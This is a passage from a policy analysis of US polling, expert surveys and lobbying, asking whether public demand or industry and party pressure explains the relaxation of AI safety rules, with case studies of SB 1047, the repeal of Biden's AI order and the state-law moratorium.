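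That age pattern reversed when Fox asked about innovation instead of China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in Fox's May 2026 poll, 88% of the oldest voters wanted regulation to put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. The China and innovation questions were worded differently and put to separate samples. Still, the results suggest that older voters are more responsive to foreign rivalry and younger ones to the promise of new technology.

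Neither Fox question stated outright that caution would make America lose its lead. Change Research, a polling company, came closer in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. Swartz, who works for the company, gives no percentages. In March 2025, Change Research had found that majorities in every party group favoured stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. For April 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. That could mean Republican support had fallen, or that Republicans react more strongly to China than to a general loss of competitiveness.

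The clearest evidence that support weakens when safety involves a trade-off comes from Republicans. In May 2026, POLITICO's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* reported a question asking people whether to prioritise making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, or developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters, 54% of those who did not identify with his MAGA movement chose safety. Those who did were evenly split, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing speed.

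MAGA voters are a Republican president's most committed supporters, and they are evenly divided, so a president who loosened safety rules in the name of beating China would please as many of them as he annoyed. The electoral argument is therefore strongest if politicians listen mainly to their base. But an even split allows a president to loosen the rules more than it pushes him to, and it appears only when the question mentions China. In the same poll, only 13% of all Trump voters said the government should stay out of regulating AI and leave it to the market.

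The split may also reflect Trump's own position, since the White House had spent months presenting AI as a race with China. MAGA voters might have adopted that view from him or already been more hawkish, and a single poll can't show which.

### Forced choices between kinds of oversight

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, also asked the likely voters in its June 2026 poll to make a series of choices. The institute published these results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The remaining respondents were unsure.

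| Option with more oversight | Share | Alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Focus on safety review | 69% | Focus on AI's opportunities | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | 68% | A light touch | 20% |
| Required government review | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |
| Government-led standards | 62% | Company-led standards | 24% |

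The institute's headline result, 78% to 8%, is the least informative because of how the options were worded. The option for standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option for no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. A company that wanted a rule removed would rarely describe its position that way. Voluntary review and company-led standards are much closer to what a government might adopt when it relaxes a rule, and they drew nearly three times as much support as no regulation. Among voters under 35, only 50% preferred required review to voluntary review.

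Some of the support for strict measures also depended on the alternative. When voters had to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with safety standards, 38% chose the identically worded ban. Many people therefore chose the ban because they objected to having no rules, and a government that replaced a strict rule with a milder one might keep their support.

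When the institute also asked about preemption, only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, said they would stop states from regulating AI altogether. Another 50% would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Many voters would accept a national law in place of state laws, but few wanted to remove state laws without a replacement.

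Other groups that want stricter rules have published similar results. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported in October that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. That finding complicates all of these questions, because pollsters treat slower development as a drawback of safety rules, while many people would regard it as a benefit. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI's growth and 18% were more excited. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that optimism about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs had fallen since 2025. People who expect little benefit from AI won't think they lose much if it arrives later.

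### Hearing the arguments against the rules

A phrase such as "even if it means developing more slowly" barely presents the case against regulation. The University of Maryland survey that asked about autonomous weapons presented it more fully. In summer 2025, the university's Program for Public Consultation had 1,202 adults read a briefing and then the arguments on each proposal. Experts from both sides had checked that the material was balanced and the arguments were the strongest available.

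The programme's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers AI that helps make important decisions about people, in areas such as healthcare, banking and hiring. Opponents argued that excessive caution would hurt innovation and that the private sector could deal with risks faster than the government. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, and between 77% and 84% found the supporting arguments convincing. At the end of the survey, 79% favoured making such programs pass a government test before use, 78% favoured government audits and 74% favoured making companies disclose how they had trained the AI.

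Many people therefore accepted that regulation has a real drawback and still wanted it. Republicans favoured the tests slightly more than Democrats did, by 84% to 81%. Both figures are above the overall 79%, so support among independents must have been lower. Support was measured only after people had read both sides, so the figures do not show how far the arguments changed anyone's view. The briefing may also have strengthened the case for regulation. According to the programme's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the briefing compared the preventative approach to the way the government requires tests of new drugs, which is a familiar and popular kind of rule.

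The programme had asked people about the same proposals in March 2024. Over the following 17 months, support for the three rules on decision-making AI barely changed, but support for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74%. One of the arguments against the ban was that it would restrict the United States while its enemies went ahead. Those enemies may have come to seem more threatening, but the surveys don't show whether this caused the drop.

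The same worry came up in focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August 2026. Participants listened to a script in favour of safety rules and an optimistic script against them, and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) says participants disbelieved many of the promised gains in health, food production and the economy. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for regulation, and the AI industry's own advertisers might have written a more persuasive script against it. A few focus groups also do not represent the public.

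A controlled experiment suggests that good news about AI can reduce support for rules. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Because the researchers randomised what people read, they can attribute the fall in support to the messages, whereas the Maryland results do not allow such a causal conclusion. They also registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result. The messages concerned energy and the environment, so the effect on support for rules on testing frontier models could be smaller or absent.

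Messages about danger have the opposite effect. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews studies in which support rose when people learned about specific risks, such as discrimination in automated decisions. It also notes that some people favour legal restrictions in principle but think governments' current efforts go too far. Anyone who wanted to relax a particular rule could appeal to these people without disputing that AI needs rules.

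### Following a party

Voters could also stop supporting safety rules because their party's leaders did, whatever the rules cost. Politicians would then have caused the change, but polls taken afterwards would make it look like public demand.

*Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked American opinion with daily surveys, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The difference persisted. The paper's hypothesis about the timing is that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. However, people can support AI development while also wanting strict rules.

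*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compared Germans' and Americans' support for four forms of AI moderation, including measures to make AI's output safer and less biased. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to want all four. The study interprets this as evidence that people take cues from party leaders, because the pattern matches what those leaders say. But people may also choose parties that already share their values, and a survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

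Republican leaders might also be able to move their voters towards restraint. In a May 2026 poll of 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, 77% said they would support President Trump negotiating an agreement with China on AI, and 9% said they would oppose it (*National Tracking Poll #2605066*, 2026). The pollsters did not ask a comparison group the question without Trump's name, so it is unclear how much his name affected support. In an undated survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen (*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*), but the statements differed in content as well as speaker.

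A proper test would tell a random group of voters that their party's leader wanted to repeal a safety rule, then compare their answers with those of voters who were told nothing. None of these studies did that. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 American state legislators, describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and lists competing definitions of the problem among the factors that could end that bipartisanship. Opinion on AI rules may have stayed fairly stable partly because neither party has yet asked its voters to oppose them.

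### Costs that nobody has tested

All these surveys describe a drawback for the country or for an industry. None asks whether people would support a safety rule if it reduced their own income or the value of the shares in their pension. None asks about missing out on a cheaper or better service either, although nearly half of the voters in Fox's December poll used AI at least once a month.

Support for safety rules could be much harder to sustain if the rules raised household costs. In the same poll, 90% of voters were extremely or very concerned about inflation and high prices, compared with 63% for AI, and 44% said they were falling behind financially (Fox News, 2025). If opponents could persuade these voters that an AI rule raised their bills, the 80% majorities might shrink considerably. A conjoint experiment could test this by attaching a monthly cost to each proposal and varying the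 amount to find where support collapses. Respondents wouldn't actually have to pay, but the result would be more informative than another question about China.

A political campaign also differs from a survey that presents each side once. Its advertisements run for months and leave out the other side's arguments, and the side with more money can buy more of them. The fall in support that Brodeur and colleagues found after positive messages might fade within days, or it might grow with repetition. Nobody has measured how support for a frontier safety rule holds up under a long, one-sided campaign against it.

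A deeper difficulty is that surveys ask people about losses before they happen. In the flood plain example, a poll taken before anyone had built a house could have found a large majority against paying for levees. The problem appeared once the houses were there. Similarly, people can sincerely say they would accept slower AI development, then change their minds when a particular rule delays a medicine or drives an employer out of their town. Even a carefully worded survey about future losses can't rule this out.

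Repeated surveys partly test whether support lasts as voters see more of AI's benefits. In the Maryland surveys, support for testing and auditing decision-making AI hardly changed between March 2024 and August 2025, although AI products spread quickly in that time. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules in both 2025 and 2026. Greater familiarity with AI has not so far produced a majority for looser rules, but few Americans in those years had lost anything they could blame on an AI safety rule.

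## What officials and experts think, and whose views policy follows

Governments could loosen AI rules that voters support if the people who make or advise on policy wanted looser ones. Surveys of these people are smaller than polls of the public and rarely reach ministers or chief executives. Most of these surveys find that officials and experts favour regulation too, though they disagree about how strict it should be.

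### Officials and legislators

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They received 524 responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

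The overall rise is statistically significant, but the difference between the two parties' rises is not, so Republicans may not have moved faster. The researchers drew a new sample for each survey, so they can't tell how many individuals changed their minds. Officials seem to have warmed to the principle of regulation, but their support for particular policies did not change significantly. Across both surveys, 72% thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

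Local officials do not write the rules for frontier models, and more than half felt they were not informed enough to make decisions about AI. But few AI companies had much reason to lobby local governments about safety in 2022 and 2023, so these answers probably show what politicians think before the industry has tried to persuade them.

State legislators have more power over AI. *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 and found that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties disagreed about the form, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did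 among the groups legislators should listen to. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The disagreement about form still matters, because governments often relax a rule by making a duty voluntary while saying they still favour regulation.

At the federal level, the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 policymakers, senior staff and opinion formers between February and April 2026. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that 51% put AI among the three areas most in need of additional federal regulation. Cryptocurrencies came second with 34%. Like the Fox News question about urgency, this question shows demand for federal action more clearly than demand for strict rules.

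The consultancy Penta Group also scored 161 candidates in the congressional primaries that six states held on 2 June. The scale ran from −100, for candidates who would shut AI down, to +100, for those who would unleash it. Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. Most Republican voters tell pollsters that they want more AI regulation, so Republican candidates appear considerably more lenient than their voters. The comparison is rough, because Penta Group inferred the candidates' views from websites, press coverage and social media, and did not place voters on the same scale.

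Republican staff in Congress fit that pattern less well. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey in which 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules and 37% wanted federal rules alone. The results were almost identical in both parties, although President Trump was pressing for federal control. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covered the survey in early February, but neither account gives the number of aides who replied.

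Some politicians have publicly asked for more AI regulation than their governments offer. After surveying its members, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) opposed attaching preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians, backed by former defence and AI ministers, called for binding rules on the most advanced systems, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. They make up less than a tenth of the two Houses, and the campaign group Control AI organised the appeal, so their views may not be typical. By contrast, Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) found indecision among the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March 2026.

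### AI experts compared with the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. Pew found the experts among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences and surveyed them between August and October 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares the British public with 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who had written AI papers and who answered in summer 2024. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and the public about the more speculative subject of AI systems that could have feelings or other experiences of their own.

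| View | Experts | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | McClain and colleagues |
| More worried that US regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | about 60% | McClain and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
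| Companies should need explicit permission to train AI on someone's work | 43% (industry), 47% (universities) | 37% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Governments should immediately regulate AI with subjective experience | 41% | 66% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |

The experts in the Pew survey were 39 points more optimistic about AI than the public, but almost as worried about weak regulation. At most 23% of them worried more about the government going too far, and 21% were unsure. People can evidently be optimistic about a technology without being lenient about regulating it. Someone who expects great benefits from AI may be especially anxious to avoid an accident that would put those benefits at risk.

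Experts were more lenient than the public about AI systems with subjective experience. Even so, 78% of researchers rejected the view that governments should never regulate such systems, compared with 70% of the public. Many researchers may have thought it too early to regulate something that might not exist.

Researchers leaned further than the British public towards strict rules on using creative work to train AI. This difference could be because a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers.

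These experts also wanted more than governments went on to provide. The Pew respondents worried about weak regulation in autumn 2024, before the American government retreated from regulation in 2025. Two thirds of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought AI developers should be responsible for what their systems do once in use. The following year, the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. The researchers may not have supported that particular law, but it is hard to see the withdrawal as a response to views like theirs. Earlier, Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) found that American computer science professors would rather have AI governed by a federal department of AI or a global regulator than by Congress, the White House or the private sector.

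Experts who want regulation do not necessarily want rules for frontier models. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry, about 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse, while only 3% named existential risk (human extinction or a similar catastrophe). Malicious use is also a reason to test frontier models, so researchers may still support such tests. Their worries may also have changed since 2024, as AI systems have become much more capable.

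The largest relevant difference among experts is by employer. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. A government that relied more on company scientists and less on academics for advice would therefore probably hear a more lenient view, even if every adviser was sincere.

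Neither sample represents all experts. Pew did not weight its expert answers because nobody knows the profession's overall make-up. About 77% of the researchers in the other survey worked in universities or research organisations, and only about 5% of those invited completed it. Neither survey could separate out the views of frontier AI company leaders, who may have the most influence.

Two laws in Colorado suggest that experts can help stricter rules to pass. *How new issues become polarized* describes a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations testified against it, no academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote with Republicans opposed. A 2022 bill to pause purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools had the support of six academics and won more Republican votes than the first. But the bills also differed in other ways, because the first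 centred on racial discrimination, which already divided the parties, and the businesses that used the technology opposed it.

Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about governments' ability to control the industry. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI by 2035. Their main concerns included AI companies capturing regulators. The forecasts could be wrong, but the responses do not suggest that these experts want the rules relaxed.

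### Whether policy follows the rich

Even small differences between elites and the public could matter if governments listened only to elites. The best-known test of whose views policy follows is *Testing Theories of American Politics* by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among affluent people, at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

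The table gives the estimated effect on the chance of a policy change when each group's support goes from its lowest to its highest level. An effect of 1 would raise that chance from 0% to 100%.

| Group | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion predicts policy quite well by itself, but has almost no effect once affluent opinion and interest groups are taken into account. When one in five affluent people favoured a change, the government made it about 18% of the time, and when four in five did, about 45% of the time. For middle-income people, the figure stayed near 30% however many of them favoured the change. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens get their way mostly when they agree with the affluent or with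 organised interests.

The views of middle-income and affluent people were closely correlated (0.78), which makes it difficult to work out which group a government was following. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same questions and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of them. On the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%, though this count treats a two-point disagreement the same as a thirty-point one.

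Peter Enns (2015) made a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. Even where middle-income and affluent people differ in how much they support policies, they tend to rank them in the same order. A government that listened only to the affluent would then adopt roughly the same policies as one that listened only to the middle. Enns found more room for unequal influence between parties, because strong partisans on opposite sides rank policies differently.

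Views on AI safety seem to depend little on income. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, support for regulation rose with income, and high-status respondents leaned towards safety, though less strongly. Suppose 80% of middle-income people and 70% of affluent people supported a safety rule. On Gilens and Page's figures, that ten-point gap would lower the chance of adopting the rule by only four or five percentage points. If Enns is right, a government that listened to either group would keep popular rules such as safety testing and hesitate over bans. Neither side of this debate would predict that governments relax AI rules because moderately rich citizens ask them to.

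Both accounts are compatible with a narrower elite influencing policy. An income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 in 2012, so people at that level are far less wealthy than a technology investor. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013), in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, interviewed 83 very wealthy people in the Chicago area and found them much more conservative than the public on economic regulation, though the interviews did not cover AI. The criticism about income also doesn't undermine the effect of interest groups in Gilens and Page's results, because those groups' positions had almost no relation to average opinion. Gilens and Page's account therefore predicts relaxation where organised industry has more influence than opposing groups, while Enns's predicts it where a governing party follows its most committed supporters.

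Gilens and Page also found a strong bias against policy change. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. If the same holds for AI, popular rules will often fail to pass, and governments will find it easy to drop rules they have only promised. But the bias should also protect rules already in force, because repealing them is a change too. Anyone who argues that elections wear down existing rules has to explain why this protection would fail.

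### Business power when few people are watching

Pepper Culpepper (2010), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, explains how companies can win without the public or most of the elite on their side. Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which an outsider buys a company against its managers' wishes. Voters paid little attention to the subject, so politicians gained little by mastering it. They relied on the managers' expertise and often left the details to informal working groups in which managers were well represented. The managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in power. Executive pay angered the public, which gave politicians a reason to take an interest, and the managers' advantages counted for less.

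AI safety fits the quiet case in one respect, since most people know little about the rules they support, as the polls on frontier models showed. If Culpepper is right, companies will do best on technical points, such as how much computing power brings a model under a law or when a duty begins. Attempts to relax the rules should face more difficulty once newspapers and candidates start discussing them. If the record of particular decisions confirms this, elections protect AI rules, provided that voters are paying attention.

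*How new issues become polarized* suggests that policy areas more visible to the public may be less open to capture but more prone to conflict between parties. If this holds for AI, companies might find it harder to get a well-known frontier safety rule quietly amended, but the other party might be more likely to repeal it after taking office.

### What politicians think voters want

Politicians can respond only to what they think voters want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared 3,765 American state politicians' estimates of their constituents' views on nine issues with constituents' actual views. In 2012 and 2014, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it most. This may be partly because Republican citizens contacted their legislators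 more often, especially Republican ones, so politicians heard from an unrepresentative group.

If this account applies to AI, politicians will overestimate how much voters oppose regulation. A minister could then loosen a rule to please voters who would rather keep it.

The prediction is less certain for AI than for the nine issues, most of which had divided liberals and conservatives for years. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, left-right ideology had little effect on how much people preferred safety, so a politician who assumed that voters were conservative would not necessarily misjudge their views on AI. The people who contact legislators about AI may also be unusually worried about it, which would lead legislators to overestimate how worried voters are. None of the surveys of officials described here asked them to estimate what their constituents wanted. Asking legislators that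 question and comparing their answers with polls from their districts would test the prediction directly.

Official channels may not correct such errors. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. Expert advisers might not do much to correct the errors either. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the survey of 4,260 researchers, AI researchers tend to attribute the public's attitudes to a lack of knowledge and want to involve people only at a late stage. An adviser who thinks this way may know that the public favours strict rules and still tell a minister to discount that preference.

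## Who asked for relaxation in the United States

Between September 2024 and December 2025, the governor of California vetoed an AI safety bill, President Trump repealed the federal government's main AI order, and Republicans in Washington tried three times to override state AI laws. Companies, investors or party leaders had publicly asked for each of these actions. There is little sign that voters had asked for them, although Trump had promised the repeal to voters before he won the election.

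### California's vetoed safety bill

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Much of the lobbying over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, took place in open letters, so it is clear who wanted what. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could push talent out of California. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress did too, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford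 computer scientist who had recently founded an AI company.

The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 100 employees of AI companies, and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. Anthropic asked for amendments, and Wiener made several of them, dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Other companies urged Newsom to veto the narrowed bill, and he did, though they may not have been the reason.

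Polls commissioned by the bill's supporters found that large majorities of Californians favoured it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against when the question emphasised the drawbacks. This is one of the few polls in which more people opposed a specific AI safety rule than supported it, and it shows what a well-funded opposition campaign might achieve. But few voters had heard the argument it tested, so it is poor evidence that voters were asking for a veto.

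When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he did not claim that voters had asked him to. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry. He may also have been thinking of a future presidential campaign and its donors, but the public record doesn't show whether he was.

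Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on regulating frontier AI. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic endorsed. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's requirement for outside audits, which most people supported in the polls described earlier.

### A promise that Trump kept

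Trump's repeal of Biden's October 2023 order fits the electoral argument better than any other American case, because he told voters he would do it before they elected him. Among many other things, the order made developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their safety tests. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel it. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

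Technology investors wanted the repeal too. David Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed him in July and gave AI policy as one of their reasons. But Trump had promised the repeal about six months before either event, so these donors can't have been its original source. Trump and the party platform presented the order mainly as a threat to free speech and innovation, which suggests that the idea came from the party's own politicians and activists. The largest developers did not lead a public campaign for repeal. Several had made voluntary promises about testing to the Biden White House before it issued the order.

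It is much harder to show that voters wanted relaxation. The main national exit poll in 2024 asked people whether democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration or foreign policy mattered most to their vote. AI was not an option. In Pew's survey from the same year, most of the public worried more about weak regulation of AI than about too much of it. Some of them must have voted for Trump, presumably for other reasons.

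A defender of the mandate could reply that every election bundles issues together, and that winners could do very little if they could act only on promises that decided votes. This is a good argument that Trump had the right to repeal the order, but it isn't evidence that voters pressed him to do it.

Almost no Republican senators voted for looser AI rules when they got the chance in July 2025. If the election had revealed a demand for such rules, they should have felt safe voting for them so soon afterwards.

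Promising to repeal an AI safety rule did not stop Trump from winning the 2024 election. The rule was also easy to repeal because it was an executive order, which a new president can cancel with a signature. If Congress had passed the reporting duty as a law, Trump would have needed majorities in both houses to repeal it.

### What companies asked the new administration for

Three days after the repeal, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and in February 2025 the White House invited comments on it. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed the 10,068 published responses. They read 45 responses from large organisations closely and used a language model to sort the rest. The table lists some of the requests they describe.

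| Organisation | Request |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal preemption, to avoid a patchwork of state rules |
| Google | Preemption of state laws that affect frontier models |
| General Catalyst Institute (venture capital) | One national standard that preempts state laws |
| Meta | Less complexity from state rules, and no export controls on openly released models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No burdensome duties based on speculative fears |
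| IBM | Voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory outside audits |
| Microsoft | Rules based on risk and sector, within existing legal frameworks |
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests where there is evidence of critical national security risks, and a permanent AI Safety Institute |

Carvão and colleagues conclude that the industry broadly favours light regulation but is not united. Established suppliers of business software and hardware tended to present themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while internet platforms, venture capital firms and frontier developers other than Anthropic more often wanted speed. The companies also disagreed about openly released models, which Meta saw as an American advantage and Anthropic as a security risk.

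These disagreements partly follow the companies' commercial interests. Meta, unlike Anthropic, releases its models openly. Requiring a test that Anthropic already runs would burden it little and may burden a smaller rival a good deal. But a company's interest in a rule does not make the rule bad, and when companies disagree, a government that relaxes a rule is yielding to some of them and siding against others.

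Anthropic lost at least one of these arguments, since the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its task within months. The companies that wanted preemption did better. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and by May House Republicans had put a ban on state AI laws in their main budget bill. The requests came before the change and resembled it, as would be expected if companies and investors were the main source of the pressure.

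The sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, had proposed a moratorium on new AI rules in 2024, before the White House asked for comments. Companies may have taken the idea from experts like Thierer, or politicians may have taken it directly from those experts.

Individuals wrote to the White House as well. Carvão and colleagues put 9,318 of the comments in a group they call civil society, compared with 16 from large technology companies and 249 from smaller ones and their investors. Civil society here is a mixed group of private citizens, universities, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase. Many of its members wanted more protection from AI's risks. In 463 cases the language model could not assign a second viewpoint because the writer made no detailed proposal and simply opposed the direction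 of AI, often describing its use of creative work as theft. People who write to the government are not typical of the public, so the comments can't replace a poll. But officials who read them would have found far more individual citizens asking for restraint than one would expect if looser rules were a popular cause.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the budget bill by a single vote on 22 May 2025. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI, without creating federal rules to replace them.

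Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium clause. Ted Cruz of Texas championed it in the Senate, and his version tied it to federal broadband money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz's committee on 8 May that it would be very difficult to comply with fifty different sets of rules. Lobbyists for several large technology companies pressed for the moratorium, and Sacks defended it from the White House.

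The moratorium drew opposition from both parties and from within the AI industry. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors signed another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the *New York Times* that it was too blunt. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect laws on children's safety and on the copying of musicians' voices. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a shorter, five-year version, then withdrew her support and proposed removing the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

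The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters expected to lose once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. A vote on the five-year version a day earlier might have been close. Even so, at most one senator thought the moratorium worth defending in a recorded vote, which would be odd if voters had been asking for it.

In a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the moratorium, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. The moratorium's history also fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because it advanced while few people were watching and collapsed within weeks of becoming well known. The House passed it inside a bill of about a thousand pages on taxes and spending. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known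 the clause was there and would have opposed it.

The clause took power away from governors and attorneys general, so their opposition is imperfect evidence of what voters wanted. But they answer to statewide electorates, and they evidently did not expect voters to punish them for defending AI laws.

### The December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. After negotiators left it out, Trump acted without Congress.

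Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Trump told White House staff to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026).

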